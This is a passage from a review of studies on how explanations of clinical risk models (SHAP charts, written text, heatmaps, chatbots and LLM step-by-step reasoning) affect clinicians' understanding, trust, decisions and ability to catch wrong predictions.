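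The experiment doesn't show whether text helped people answer correctly, because its analysis of correct answers combined results for the Occlusion-1 chart and text. Its only evidence for text is how well readers thought they understood it. The public rated their understanding of the text at 6.55 out of 10, but their answers about Occlusion-1 percentages were no better than guesses.

### Why clinicians scored 98% on a sepsis tool

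These results seem to contradict those of Watson and colleagues, in whose study 30 clinicians correctly interpreted a sepsis test's SHAP values in 98% of assessments. This is probably because the two studies tested different kinds of understanding. Watson's clinicians interpreted the values displayed for particular patients, and the sepsis test's sample screen already sorts these by direction. The most similar task in the QCancer experiment was naming the most important feature, which most people also did well.

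The length and colour of a bar don't show how the software calculated the number, which a clinician must know to choose the correct definition of it. A clinician could therefore score 100% on a test of reading the bars and fail a test of what the numbers mean. Reading the bars is enough for deciding which blood result to recheck. But a clinician who wants to know what the risk would be without a symptom has to understand what the number means to tell whether the chart shows this.

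### Seven ways to explain a psychosis prediction

Explaining a prediction is harder when the input is a conversation instead of a list of measurements. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis from the transcript of a clinical interview. The software divides the transcript into 15 symptom areas, such as suspiciousness. A language model summarizes each part, a classifier labels each summary as high-risk or healthy, and the majority label is the prediction.

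SHAP gives a value to every word the classifier reads. The standard displays are a bar chart of the most influential words and a copy of the text with those words highlighted. Fong and colleagues worked with clinicians on alternatives. One is a bar chart of the average SHAP value for each symptom area. Another shows the sentence that contributed most to the high-risk label. A third is a short paragraph, written by a language model, that describes an influential symptom and quotes the patient.

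Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants then rated how interpretable each format was, from 1 to 5.

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Highlighted words | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One paragraph | 4.08 |
| Paragraphs on several symptoms | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with one paragraph | 4.32 |

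The combination of chart and text was rated highest, but the top four formats did not differ significantly from one another. All four were rated significantly higher than the two displays of single words. This is good evidence that these specialists dislike seeing single words alone, but it does little to show that they need a chart as well as a paragraph.

Much of the improvement came from changing what the bars represented. Changing them from words to symptoms raised the chart's rating by 1.53 points, and adding a paragraph of text raised it by another 0.61. A developer whose chart gets poor ratings should therefore check whether its bars represent things clinicians think about before replacing it with prose. In a model that uses blood tests, for example, one bar for kidney function may be clearer than separate bars for three related results.

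The ratings don't show that the specialists understood the model. The questionnaire asked them to consider whether they understood why the system had made its decision, but it had no questions with right answers. After seven explanations, one respondent was still unsure about something as basic as whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary.

The paragraphs also contain less information about the model than they seem to. SHAP determines which symptom a paragraph covers, but the language model is instructed only to rewrite that part of the interview for a clinician, so the paragraph describes what the patient said, not how the classifier weighed it. An automated check found that 6.76% of the statements contradicted their source.

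In their comments, six specialists asked for a graph with text, and four wanted shorter text, such as bullet points instead of full sentences. Even readers who prefer text can therefore find a paragraph too long.

### Reasons written by a different model

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, compared text with highlighting for a model that reads intensive-care admission notes and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. They surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, 25 of whom were nurses. Each clinician saw four kinds of explanation:

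- words highlighted by LIME, which alters the note and records how the prediction changes
- words highlighted according to the model's attention weights, which are internal numbers that control how much each word influences the processing of the others
- three similar past patients
- reasons for and against the prediction, written by GPT-4.

Fifteen clinicians preferred GPT-4's reasons and 12 preferred the LIME highlights. Nobody ranked the attention highlights first, and 21 complained that the highlighted words, which included "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome. The clinicians liked explanations based on similar patients least for use in practice, although more of them reported increased trust from these than from either kind of highlighting.

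A lead of 15 to 12 is small, and the text had two advantages. GPT-4 received the note and the prediction but not the calculation behind it, so it could choose the most convincing medical reasons. LIME had to report the words that affected the model's output, including any that made no clinical sense. Hou and Wang also checked the examples beforehand to ensure that none contained obvious errors.

Fifteen clinicians described the written reasons as accurate, which in Hou and Wang's analysis means that the explanations matched the clinicians' expectations and way of thinking. The explanations would have seemed just as plausible if the model had relied on something else entirely.

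The comments suggest that the best format depends on how much time a clinician has. One participant said that highlighting saves time and that written reasons go deeper when there is time to read them. The ratings show a smaller difference in time saved. Ten of the 15 clinicians who preferred text thought it would save considerable or significant time, as did nine of the 12 who preferred LIME. These were estimates, since nobody timed the clinicians.

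### When clinicians preferred the chart

The heart specialists and nurses interviewed by Haas and colleagues had the opposite preference. Most ranked the SHAP chart first, and ten of the 15 ranked the one written explanation last. One cardiologist said that in everyday practice "visualization beats text".

The text was at a disadvantage, however, because it was a rule that mentioned only two of the seven blood measurements and gave the risk as between 67% and 100%. Ten participants felt they learned little from it. A paragraph covering all seven measurements might have done better.

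Most comparisons of format also change the information shown. Haas and colleagues compared a full chart with a two-item rule, and Hou and Wang compared highlighted words with reasons from another model, so readers in both studies may have preferred the information rather than the way it was presented. Rago and colleagues presented the same Occlusion-1 values as both a chart and text. The public rated the text as clearer, while the students rated the two about equally.

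### Letting clinicians ask questions

A written explanation answers the questions its developer expected. *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025) describes a system that adds a chatbot to a screen of charts so that clinicians can ask their own questions. The charts show the patient's measurements, the importance of each feature, typical values among patients with the same prediction, and changes that would lower the risk.

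If a question to the chatbot matches an analysis that the software can run, such as ranking the features, a small language model translates it into a command and the software calculates the answer from the risk model. All other questions go to Claude Haiku, a general-purpose language model, together with the patient's data, the recent conversation and the chart on the screen. Claude Haiku's answers could include reasons that the risk model never used. The interface should label which answers are calculated and which are written by Claude Haiku, because a clinician is unlikely to notice the difference from the wording.

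Thirty health professionals, mostly nurses, tried the system online. Twenty-nine said the chatbot helped them explore and understand the explanations, and 20 said its text made the charts clearer. The chart of typical values was particularly confusing. It compared the range the software had found among similar predictions with the range in medical guidelines, and eight people said the chatbot helped them tell the two ranges apart.

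Participants' ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.77 out of 5 in the first task to 4.05 in the last, which focused on the chatbot. The study had no control group, so practice with the system may explain some or all of the rise. The researchers also excluded people who asked far fewer questions than the others, which may have removed those who found the chatbot least useful. No question had a right answer, so the study shows only that the remaining participants liked having text beside the charts and felt that it helped.

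Two participants thought clinicians might stop needing the chatbot once they were familiar with the charts. If so, a hospital could offer the chatbot mainly to new users, which would also limit the number of generated answers that someone has to check.

In a smaller study, *A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results in Diabetes Risk* (2026), 12 users rated the helpfulness of graphics combined with text at 4.67 out of 5. They rated the clarity of the bar chart and the pie chart at 3.75 each. The paper reports an overall score of 4.31 for "user comprehension", but this score is an average of the users' own ratings.

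A fixed explanation can be easier for clinicians to use than an interactive one. In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026), 17 clinicians assessed patients for sepsis risk with two interfaces. One showed a fixed summary of feature importance with a written clinical interpretation, and the other let clinicians investigate the model interactively. The fixed version scored 85.9 out of 100 for usability, against 71.3 for the interactive one, and took less time and mental effort.

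The clinicians' decisions were about equally accurate with the fixed version (72.5%) and the interactive one (74.5%). The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 16 points in favour of the fixed version to 18 points in favour of the interactive one, so the study could have missed a large effect in either direction. One version was clearly easier to use, but the study detected no difference in accuracy. The participants suggested combining the two interfaces.

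### Matching the format to the task

For a single risk score, a sensible default is a ranked bar chart with a template sentence beside each bar, using the same numbers. The sentence beside Joyce's first bar could read "Difficulty swallowing: without it, the estimate would be 1.1% instead of 31.9%". Clinicians in a hurry can look at the bars, and those who want to know what a bar means can read its sentence. Using a template also avoids errors a language model could introduce. This design fits the preferences readers have reported, but a developer would still need to test whether clinicians understand it.

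| Reader's task | Format favoured | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| See the main factors at a glance | Ranked bar chart | Weak. Twelve of 15 participants in Haas and colleagues ranked it first, but the text they saw covered only two measurements. |
| Understand what one percentage means | Template text for the public, no clear winner for medical students | Weak. In Rago and colleagues, the public felt that they understood text better than a chart of the same numbers. The analysis of correct answers did not separate text from chart. |
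| See why a model flagged a clinical interview | Whole sentences, with or without a chart of symptoms | Moderate for preference, none for comprehension. The 28 specialists in Fong and colleagues clearly preferred these formats to isolated words. |
| Scan a long note quickly | Highlighted words, if they are relevant | Weak. It rests on comments from clinicians in Hou and Wang, more of whom preferred text overall. |
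| Make sense of an unfamiliar chart | Chart with text or a chatbot | Weak. Twenty of 30 health professionals said that the diabetes chatbot's text made the charts clearer, but there was no control group. |
| Make the right decision about a patient | No format favoured | Very weak. Fredriksdotter and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between a fixed and an interactive display, with only 17 clinicians. |

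## Whether an explanation changes clinical decisions

Clinicians can like an explanation, read it correctly and still treat the patient as they would have without it. To measure an explanation's influence, researchers need to know what the clinician would otherwise have decided. Many ask clinicians for a judgement before and after showing them the score. Others present the same patient case to groups of clinicians who see different amounts of information, and compare the groups' decisions.

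### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, researchers can calculate how far the advice moved it:

> Weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

Suppose a GP thinks a patient has a 10% risk of bowel cancer, a risk model gives 30%, and the GP then settles on 22%. The weight of advice is (10 − 22) / (10 − 30), or 0.6, so the GP moved 60% of the way to the model's figure. A weight of 0 means the GP ignored the advice, and 1 means the GP adopted it. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and researchers have to leave the case out. The weight measures only reliance, so a GP who adopts a badly wrong score also gets a 1.

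Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, review earlier experiments on everyday estimates and forecasts, most of them with students. Participants usually stayed closer to their own first estimate than to the advice. One proposed reason is that people know the grounds for their own estimate but not the adviser's. If so, showing the adviser's reasons should lead people to give the advice more weight. This is the best theoretical argument for expecting a feature-importance chart to change decisions.

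Clinicians seem to give an algorithm's advice a fair amount of weight even when it comes without an explanation. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, they gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.44, compared with 0.31 for another clinician's advice.

### GPs and a bowel cancer score

In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) tested 157 GPs in England on 20 vignettes of patients with possible bowel cancer. For each patient, the GPs estimated the risk and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to refer the patient urgently. They then saw the patient's QCancer score, without being told which algorithm produced it, and could revise both answers.

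The GPs moved to a different point on the referral scale in 26% of the 3,140 responses. They switched between referring and not referring in only 3%, with 47 switches away from referral and 48 towards it.

The GPs' risk estimates moved much further. Pálfi and colleagues analysed the same responses and found an average weight of advice of 0.54, meaning that GPs moved their estimates just over halfway towards the score on average. However, the weight was between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 12% of cases. GPs kept their own estimate in 29% and adopted the score in 27%.

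A clinician's risk estimate can change a lot without crossing the threshold for action. In the responses where GPs became less inclined to refer, their average estimate fell from 22.6% to 7.6%, which is still more than twice the 3% referral threshold. The GPs were also cautious about becoming less concerned. They had overestimated the risk, compared with QCancer, in 70% of responses, but the odds of changing their inclination to refer were about three times as high when they had underestimated it. One GP wrote that when the algorithm gave a low estimate for a patient they would have referred, "I often ignored it".

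The share of appropriate decisions rose from 63% to 68%, counting "uncertain" as inappropriate. Kostopoulou and colleagues defined an appropriate decision as one that matched QCancer's score and the 3% threshold, so a GP who followed a mistaken score would also count as improving. The result shows that GPs can bring their decisions closer to a score, but the benefit to patients depends on how good the score is.

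Before starting, a randomly chosen half of the GPs read how researchers had developed the algorithm from the records of 2.5 million patients and how accurate it was. Nine in ten of this group said they would trust it. At the end, they rated the algorithm 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other GPs did, but it influenced their referral decisions no more than it influenced the other GPs' decisions.

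That information described the algorithm in general and gave no reasons for individual scores. The same research group's follow-up study did give reasons, in the chart of feature weights, but Rago and colleagues report that the chart raised neither GPs' trust nor their uptake of the advice. Its bars came from the model's regression coefficients, so a GP who had guessed 4% and saw a score of 12% could not have used them to explain the 8-point difference. A chart in percentage points might do better, but if people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, even this chart should have helped somewhat.

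The score itself again had a small effect when Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, tested 200 GPs who had not taken part before. This time the GPs answered the referral question first and described the risk in words such as "low" or "medium", so that they had no numerical estimate of their own to stick to. They left their referral answers unchanged 75% of the time, almost the same rate as in the first study.

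### Sepsis doses with and without reasons

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of a feature list in intensive care. The researchers used the AI Clinician, a system that suggests hourly doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Doctors disagree about the best doses, and no test can show which are best for a given patient, so the researchers could measure how much a suggestion changed doctors' prescriptions but not whether it improved them.

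Each of 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for 16 patients, the first four for practice. Every doctor worked under four conditions: with the patient's data alone, and with the data plus either other doctors' doses for similar patients, the AI Clinician's suggested doses, or those suggested doses and a list of the five most important features. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions. The table shows how far their doses differed, in either direction, from the doses that doctors chose with the data alone.

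| Added to the patient's data | Fluid (ml an hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses and five features | 85 | 0.05 |

The suggested doses influenced the doctors, but adding reasons had no measurable further effect. The doctors spent about as long on each patient when the suggestion came with reasons (83 seconds) as when it came alone (79 seconds).

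Afterwards the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average of 2.2 and senior doctors 2.0. The ratings did not correlate with how closely each doctor had followed the doses that came with explanations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of judging medical explanations by what doctors report about them.

Both results are limited by the experiment's unusual feature list. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests the same doses for everyone in a group, and the list showed the five features on which the patient was closest to the group's average. An unremarkable sodium level could therefore top the list because it was typical of the group. Several doctors complained that the listed features made little physiological sense. A SHAP chart would be more relevant because it shows how much each feature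 contributed to a model's output, so this experiment doesn't rule out that one would have had more effect.

The lack of correlation can also be interpreted in more than one way. A doctor's dose can be close to the suggested one because the explanation was persuasive, because the suggestion was persuasive on its own, or because the doctor would have chosen that dose anyway. A better test would compare the ratings with how much the explanation alone changed each doctor's dose.

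### Ten clinicians estimating the age of a fetus

An Oxford team, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), tested whether adding an explanation to a model's estimate changed clinicians' judgments, though with images and only ten participants. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, they asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The participants repeated the task at least a day later with a model's estimate beside each image, and again after at least another day with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar-looking parts of images from the model's training data.

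| | Image only | With the model's estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate cut the average error by a third. Of the further changes in the last column, only the small rise in confidence was statistically significant, and it may be due to practice, since everyone did the three rounds in the same order. The group would have done even better by copying the model's estimates, which had an average error of 9.4 days.

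Participants reacted to the explanations in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. Six became more accurate with explanations and four became less accurate. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their average error fell by 7 days. Another, whose agreement fell from 97% to 69%, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and their error rose by more than 4 days.

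Nicolson and colleagues also examined whether clinicians relied on the model at the right times. An age estimate is never exactly right, so they compared the model's error with the error in the clinician's first estimate. They counted moving towards the model's estimate as appropriate reliance if the model was closer to the truth, and as over-reliance if it was further away. They counted keeping the first estimate when the model was closer as under-reliance.

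Under this definition, a clinician can over-rely on the model even when following it improves her estimate. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, a sonographer first estimates 180 days, and the model estimates 230. If she moves to 195, her error falls from 20 days to 5, but she has over-relied because the model's estimate was worse than her first one. Reliance was appropriate for 66% of images without explanations and 69% with them, which is not a significant difference. With explanations, the clinicians failed to follow a better estimate from the model about twice as often as they followed a worse one.

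In the Oxford comparison, participants who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose accuracy had improved (an absolute correlation of 0.74), contrary to what the intensive-care doctors' ratings would suggest. This comparison isolates the effect of the explanation better, but with ten people, one or two unusual participants can produce or destroy a correlation. None of the other characteristics the team examined, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have identified in advance which staff to show the explanations to.

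### Other experiments

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, concludes that AI tools sometimes improve clinicians' decisions and sometimes do not, and that the reasons are often unclear.

Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, discuss a pilot study for an expert group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. Clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy rose overall when they saw explanations of individual predictions, although the group worried about over-reliance. Rago and colleagues cite a study in which interactive explanations raised trust and accuracy among health professionals. In another study they cite, on COVID-19 risk predictions, users found feature charts easy to interpret but trusted the predictions no more than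 without the charts.

Some apparent successes depend on what the researchers compared the explanation with. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians recommended a confirmatory test for 51% of negative cases when they saw an AI prediction with feature contributions, compared with 30% when they used the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat. But the AI and the Centor score are different tools, so the difference may not be due to the explanation. When clinicians saw the AI's accuracy figures instead of feature contributions, the rate was 45%, and when they saw similar examples, it was 40%. The three AI versions did not differ significantly.

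Clinicians may also not open an explanation. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, a randomised study, tested a system that advises when to switch patients from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. A trade-press summary, *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions*, reports that most decisions were similar with and without the system and that clinicians used the explanations infrequently.

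### Why a chart may add little for an expert

In *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact perceived usefulness* (2024), researchers gave 12 clinicians simulated records of patients who might have sepsis. Each record included clinical data, notes and an early warning score, which estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate. In their first case, the clinicians used the clinical data and did not mention the score. After the interviewers asked about it, the clinicians discussed it in later cases, but they were unsure how to interpret or apply it. They thought it would be most useful in a list of many patients, to help them choose whom to see first.

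A risk score adds information when a clinician is looking at a list of 30 ward patients, because nobody has just read all 30 records. A clinician who has just read one patient's record already knows that the respiratory rate is 28 and the blood pressure is low. A feature-importance chart for that patient repeats those measurements and shows how much each one moved the score. The clinician learns about the model but gets no new facts about the patient.

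The score combines the measurements, which clinicians find hard to do themselves. GPs' first estimates of bowel cancer risk differed from QCancer's by 16.5 points on average. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that GPs seldom put a number on a patient's risk and get no systematic feedback that would correct their estimates. This may explain why the score alone influenced them and adding a chart of what went into it had no further effect.

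Less experienced doctors have more to gain from explanations. Nagendran and colleagues cite a chest X-ray experiment in which explanations improved the accuracy of doctors who were not specialists in the task but not that of the specialists.

A decision also depends on things that a chart of the score can't show. In the 2025 study, Kostopoulou and colleagues asked GPs how much good and harm they thought referrals do. Their view of the benefit to patients was the strongest predictor of whether they referred, and seeing the score did not significantly weaken its influence. GPs who thought it much worse to miss a cancer than to refer a patient needlessly also referred more. On average, the GPs would accept 43 referrals of patients without cancer to find one patient with it, and 17% would accept 90 or more. One cancer in 91 referrals is a rate of 1.1%. A GP who accepts that rate has good reason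 to refer a patient whose score is 2%, no matter how clearly a chart explains the score.

Experiments that measure the average weight clinicians give to a model's advice can miss a benefit of explanations. An explanation should make clinicians follow some scores more and others less. For example, a nurse should discount a high sepsis score if the chart shows that it rests mainly on a blood pressure reading the nurse knows to be faulty, but act on it if it rests on a trend the nurse had overlooked. Across many patients these effects could cancel out, leaving the average weight unchanged even though decisions improved. The Oxford measure of appropriate reliance could have detected this improvement and did not, but with ten participants it could have missed a modest effect. Experiments in which researchers deliberately include wrong predictions test for such an improvement more directly.

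### Justification, teaching and auditing

Another reply is that explanations shouldn't be judged by whether they influence decisions. The Toronto clinicians interviewed in 2019 mainly wanted explanations to help them justify decisions to patients and colleagues. Alattal and colleagues similarly note that clinicians already justify a diagnosis by pointing to the patient's symptoms, test results and history. An explanation that helps a doctor write a referral letter could be worth having even if the doctor would have referred the patient anyway, so the doctor could reasonably rate it as useful.

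This defence has limits. The intensive-care doctors rated their feature list at about 2 out of 5, so they apparently saw little use for it of any kind. A chart can also support the statement that QCancer gave a high score mainly because of difficulty swallowing, but it doesn't supply the reason to refer, which is that the score exceeds the threshold in a guideline.

Some evidence suggests that seeing risk scores helps clinicians learn to estimate risk themselves. In the first GP study, the average gap between the GPs' unaided estimates and QCancer's score shrank from 17.3 points in the first session to 15.7 in the second, at least a day later. Several GPs said they had learned how particular symptoms affect the risk. They had seen only the scores, so the study didn't test whether a feature chart would speed up the learning. A trainee who also sees how much each symptom added to the score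 might well learn faster. Researchers could test this by giving some trainees the score alone and others the score with a chart, then asking all of them to estimate risks unaided.

Auditing means checking the model itself, before or after a hospital adopts it. Alattal and colleagues argue that explanations can help show that predictions rest on reliable clinical variables and agree with medical knowledge. Developers, regulators and hospital safety teams would read these explanations, and they have hours to spend and can compare hundreds of patients. The main reason charts have a weak effect at the bedside doesn't apply to auditors, because they have not examined the patient and want to learn about the model.

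HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Babic and co-authors doubt that explanations make anyone more accountable, and call the link between explainability and accountability a possible "red herring". They point out that a medical AI system may have several components, each opaque, so an investigator would have to piece together a series of partial explanations.

The objection is weak for a tool like QCancer, which is a single regression model with published code. It is stronger when one program extracts symptoms from the doctor's notes, a second calculates the risk and a third decides whether to send an alert. A SHAP chart would cover only the second program, so an investigator would have to compare the notes with the extracted symptoms to find a mistake by the first.

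## Whether an explanation helps clinicians catch a wrong prediction

Explanations could improve decisions by leading clinicians to reject more of a model's mistakes. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the FDA asks developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review the reasoning behind its output. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, describe explanations as a way for doctors to "debug" a model's advice before deciding whether to take it.

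### What the safety argument assumes

The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. The explanation shows the reasons the model used.
2. When a prediction is wrong, those reasons look wrong to a clinician.
3. The clinician notices and overrides the prediction.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* discusses a well-known model that predicts pneumonia patients' risk of death so that doctors can choose which ones to admit. In the training data, pneumonia patients who also had asthma died less often because hospitals had sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. The model therefore learned that asthma lowers the risk, and its low scores could lead a doctor to send home someone who needs hospital care. A feature-importance chart would show that asthma had lowered the score, and a doctor would find that absurd and distrust the prediction.

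The case is persuasive partly because the mistake is easy to recognise. Most of the experiments below tested clinicians on more ordinary mistakes, and the largest deliberately showed them the model's bad reasons.

### Heatmaps that lit up the wrong part of the X-ray

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients unaided and six with a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate for three of those six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three. They randomly assigned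 clinicians to see the predictions alone or with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to estimate age and presented its output as a pneumonia prediction, so its heatmaps highlighted features such as bone density instead of the lungs.

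| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 73.0% |
| Accurate model, prediction only | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model, a gain that could be due to chance (the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point recovery would leave more than a third of the loss.

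This is a strong test of whether clinicians notice and override a wrong prediction, because the other two assumptions largely held. The heatmaps correctly showed that the model was using bone, and bone density isn't evidence of pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Sarah Jabbour told the university that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating", and a heatmap doesn't make that easy. A reader has to know that the colour marks influence on the prediction and that influence outside the lungs is a bad sign. A plain sentence such as "this prediction is based mainly on the patient's bones" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include written explanations.

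Taken at face value, these figures imply that the predictions alone do more good than harm only if the model is biased for fewer than about one patient in five. With heatmaps, the limit rises to about one in three. That increase depends on two small differences, either of which could be due to chance, so it doesn't justify a hospital accepting a worse model because it comes with explanations.

A study with brain scans also found little benefit from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

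### Right and wrong advice, good and bad explanations

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the software suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion came alone for 20 X-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with text for 20, and with both for 20. The researchers chose the cases so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time in every condition.

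The software generated its text after choosing a finding, in the style of the radiology reports it was trained on. When it chose the wrong finding, it generated text supporting that finding. The procedure doesn't ensure that the text reflects why the model chose the finding, though readers could easily assume it does.

Three expert radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Clinical correctness is separate from faithfulness, since a true statement about the X-ray may not have influenced the model. The researchers split the ratings at the midpoint and combined them with whether the advice was right, giving four kinds of explanation.

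| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice wrong** | *Revealing.* The software wrongly suggests a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanation helps the doctor see the mistake. | *Misleading.* The software wrongly suggests bleeding into the lung, and its good explanation wins the doctor over. |
| **Advice right** | *Confusing.* The software correctly suggests that the patient has inhaled food or fluid, but its poor explanation puts the doctor off. | *Convincing.* The software correctly suggests pneumonia and gives good evidence for it. |

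The safety argument applies only to explanations that reveal a wrong prediction. A tool that produces these will also produce some of the other three kinds, and a mistake is harder to catch with a misleading explanation than with none.

When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw text with a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. Misleading explanations were the most harmful. When the text was mostly correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice than when they saw no explanation.

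Text had the opposite effect when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, beating heatmaps by 6.6 points and the combination by 5.7. People agreed more with the software when it gave its reasons in sentences, whether or not the sentences were any good, which would explain both results. They agreed 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% on average in the other conditions. Kayser and colleagues call the over-reliance severe, which is a strong description of a 3.5-point gap. Across all cases the gains and losses cancelled out, and the four conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy.

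Participants nevertheless liked text best. Its average rank was 1.85 out of 4, compared with 2.05 for the combination, 2.98 for no explanation and 3.11 for heatmaps. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both were equally accurate.

Heatmaps came closer than text to working as a safety check. When participants correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated a heatmap as more useful the less correct it was, which suggests that a heatmap highlighting an implausible area had alerted them to the error. Ratings of text explanations showed no such pattern. Errors in text may be harder to notice because a fluent sentence about the wrong finding can still sound plausible, whereas a heatmap that highlights the shoulder is clearly not showing pneumonia.

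Combining the two worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice (the revealing and convincing cases). The combination then beat no explanation by 6.3 points and text alone by 7.1. It also took longest, at 43.1 seconds per X-ray against 36.0 with no explanation. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, some effects were no longer significant, but the benefit of the combination in these cases was. Developers can't count on this match, though, because nobody knows at the bedside whether a good explanation accompanies good advice.

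### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The best evidence for written explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. A control group worked alone, while three other groups each saw advice from an early-2024 version of GPT-4 in a different format.

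| Advice from GPT-4 | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points |

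Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

Radiologists' responses to wrong advice only partly support that conclusion. They followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. With the bare diagnosis, they did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the few words around it were correct. So the reasoning didn't make them better at rejecting mistakes. It does look much safer than the list of five diseases, whose wrong first suggestion radiologists followed 63% to 80% of the time. The researchers suspect that such a list feels complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diseases.

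Most of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the answer alone seems to come from the cases that GPT-4 got right. When the text around a correct diagnosis contained mistakes, radiologists still followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 81.2% without it. GPT-4 was also right about one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step, which would raise the radiologists' scores even if the explanation didn't influence their decisions.

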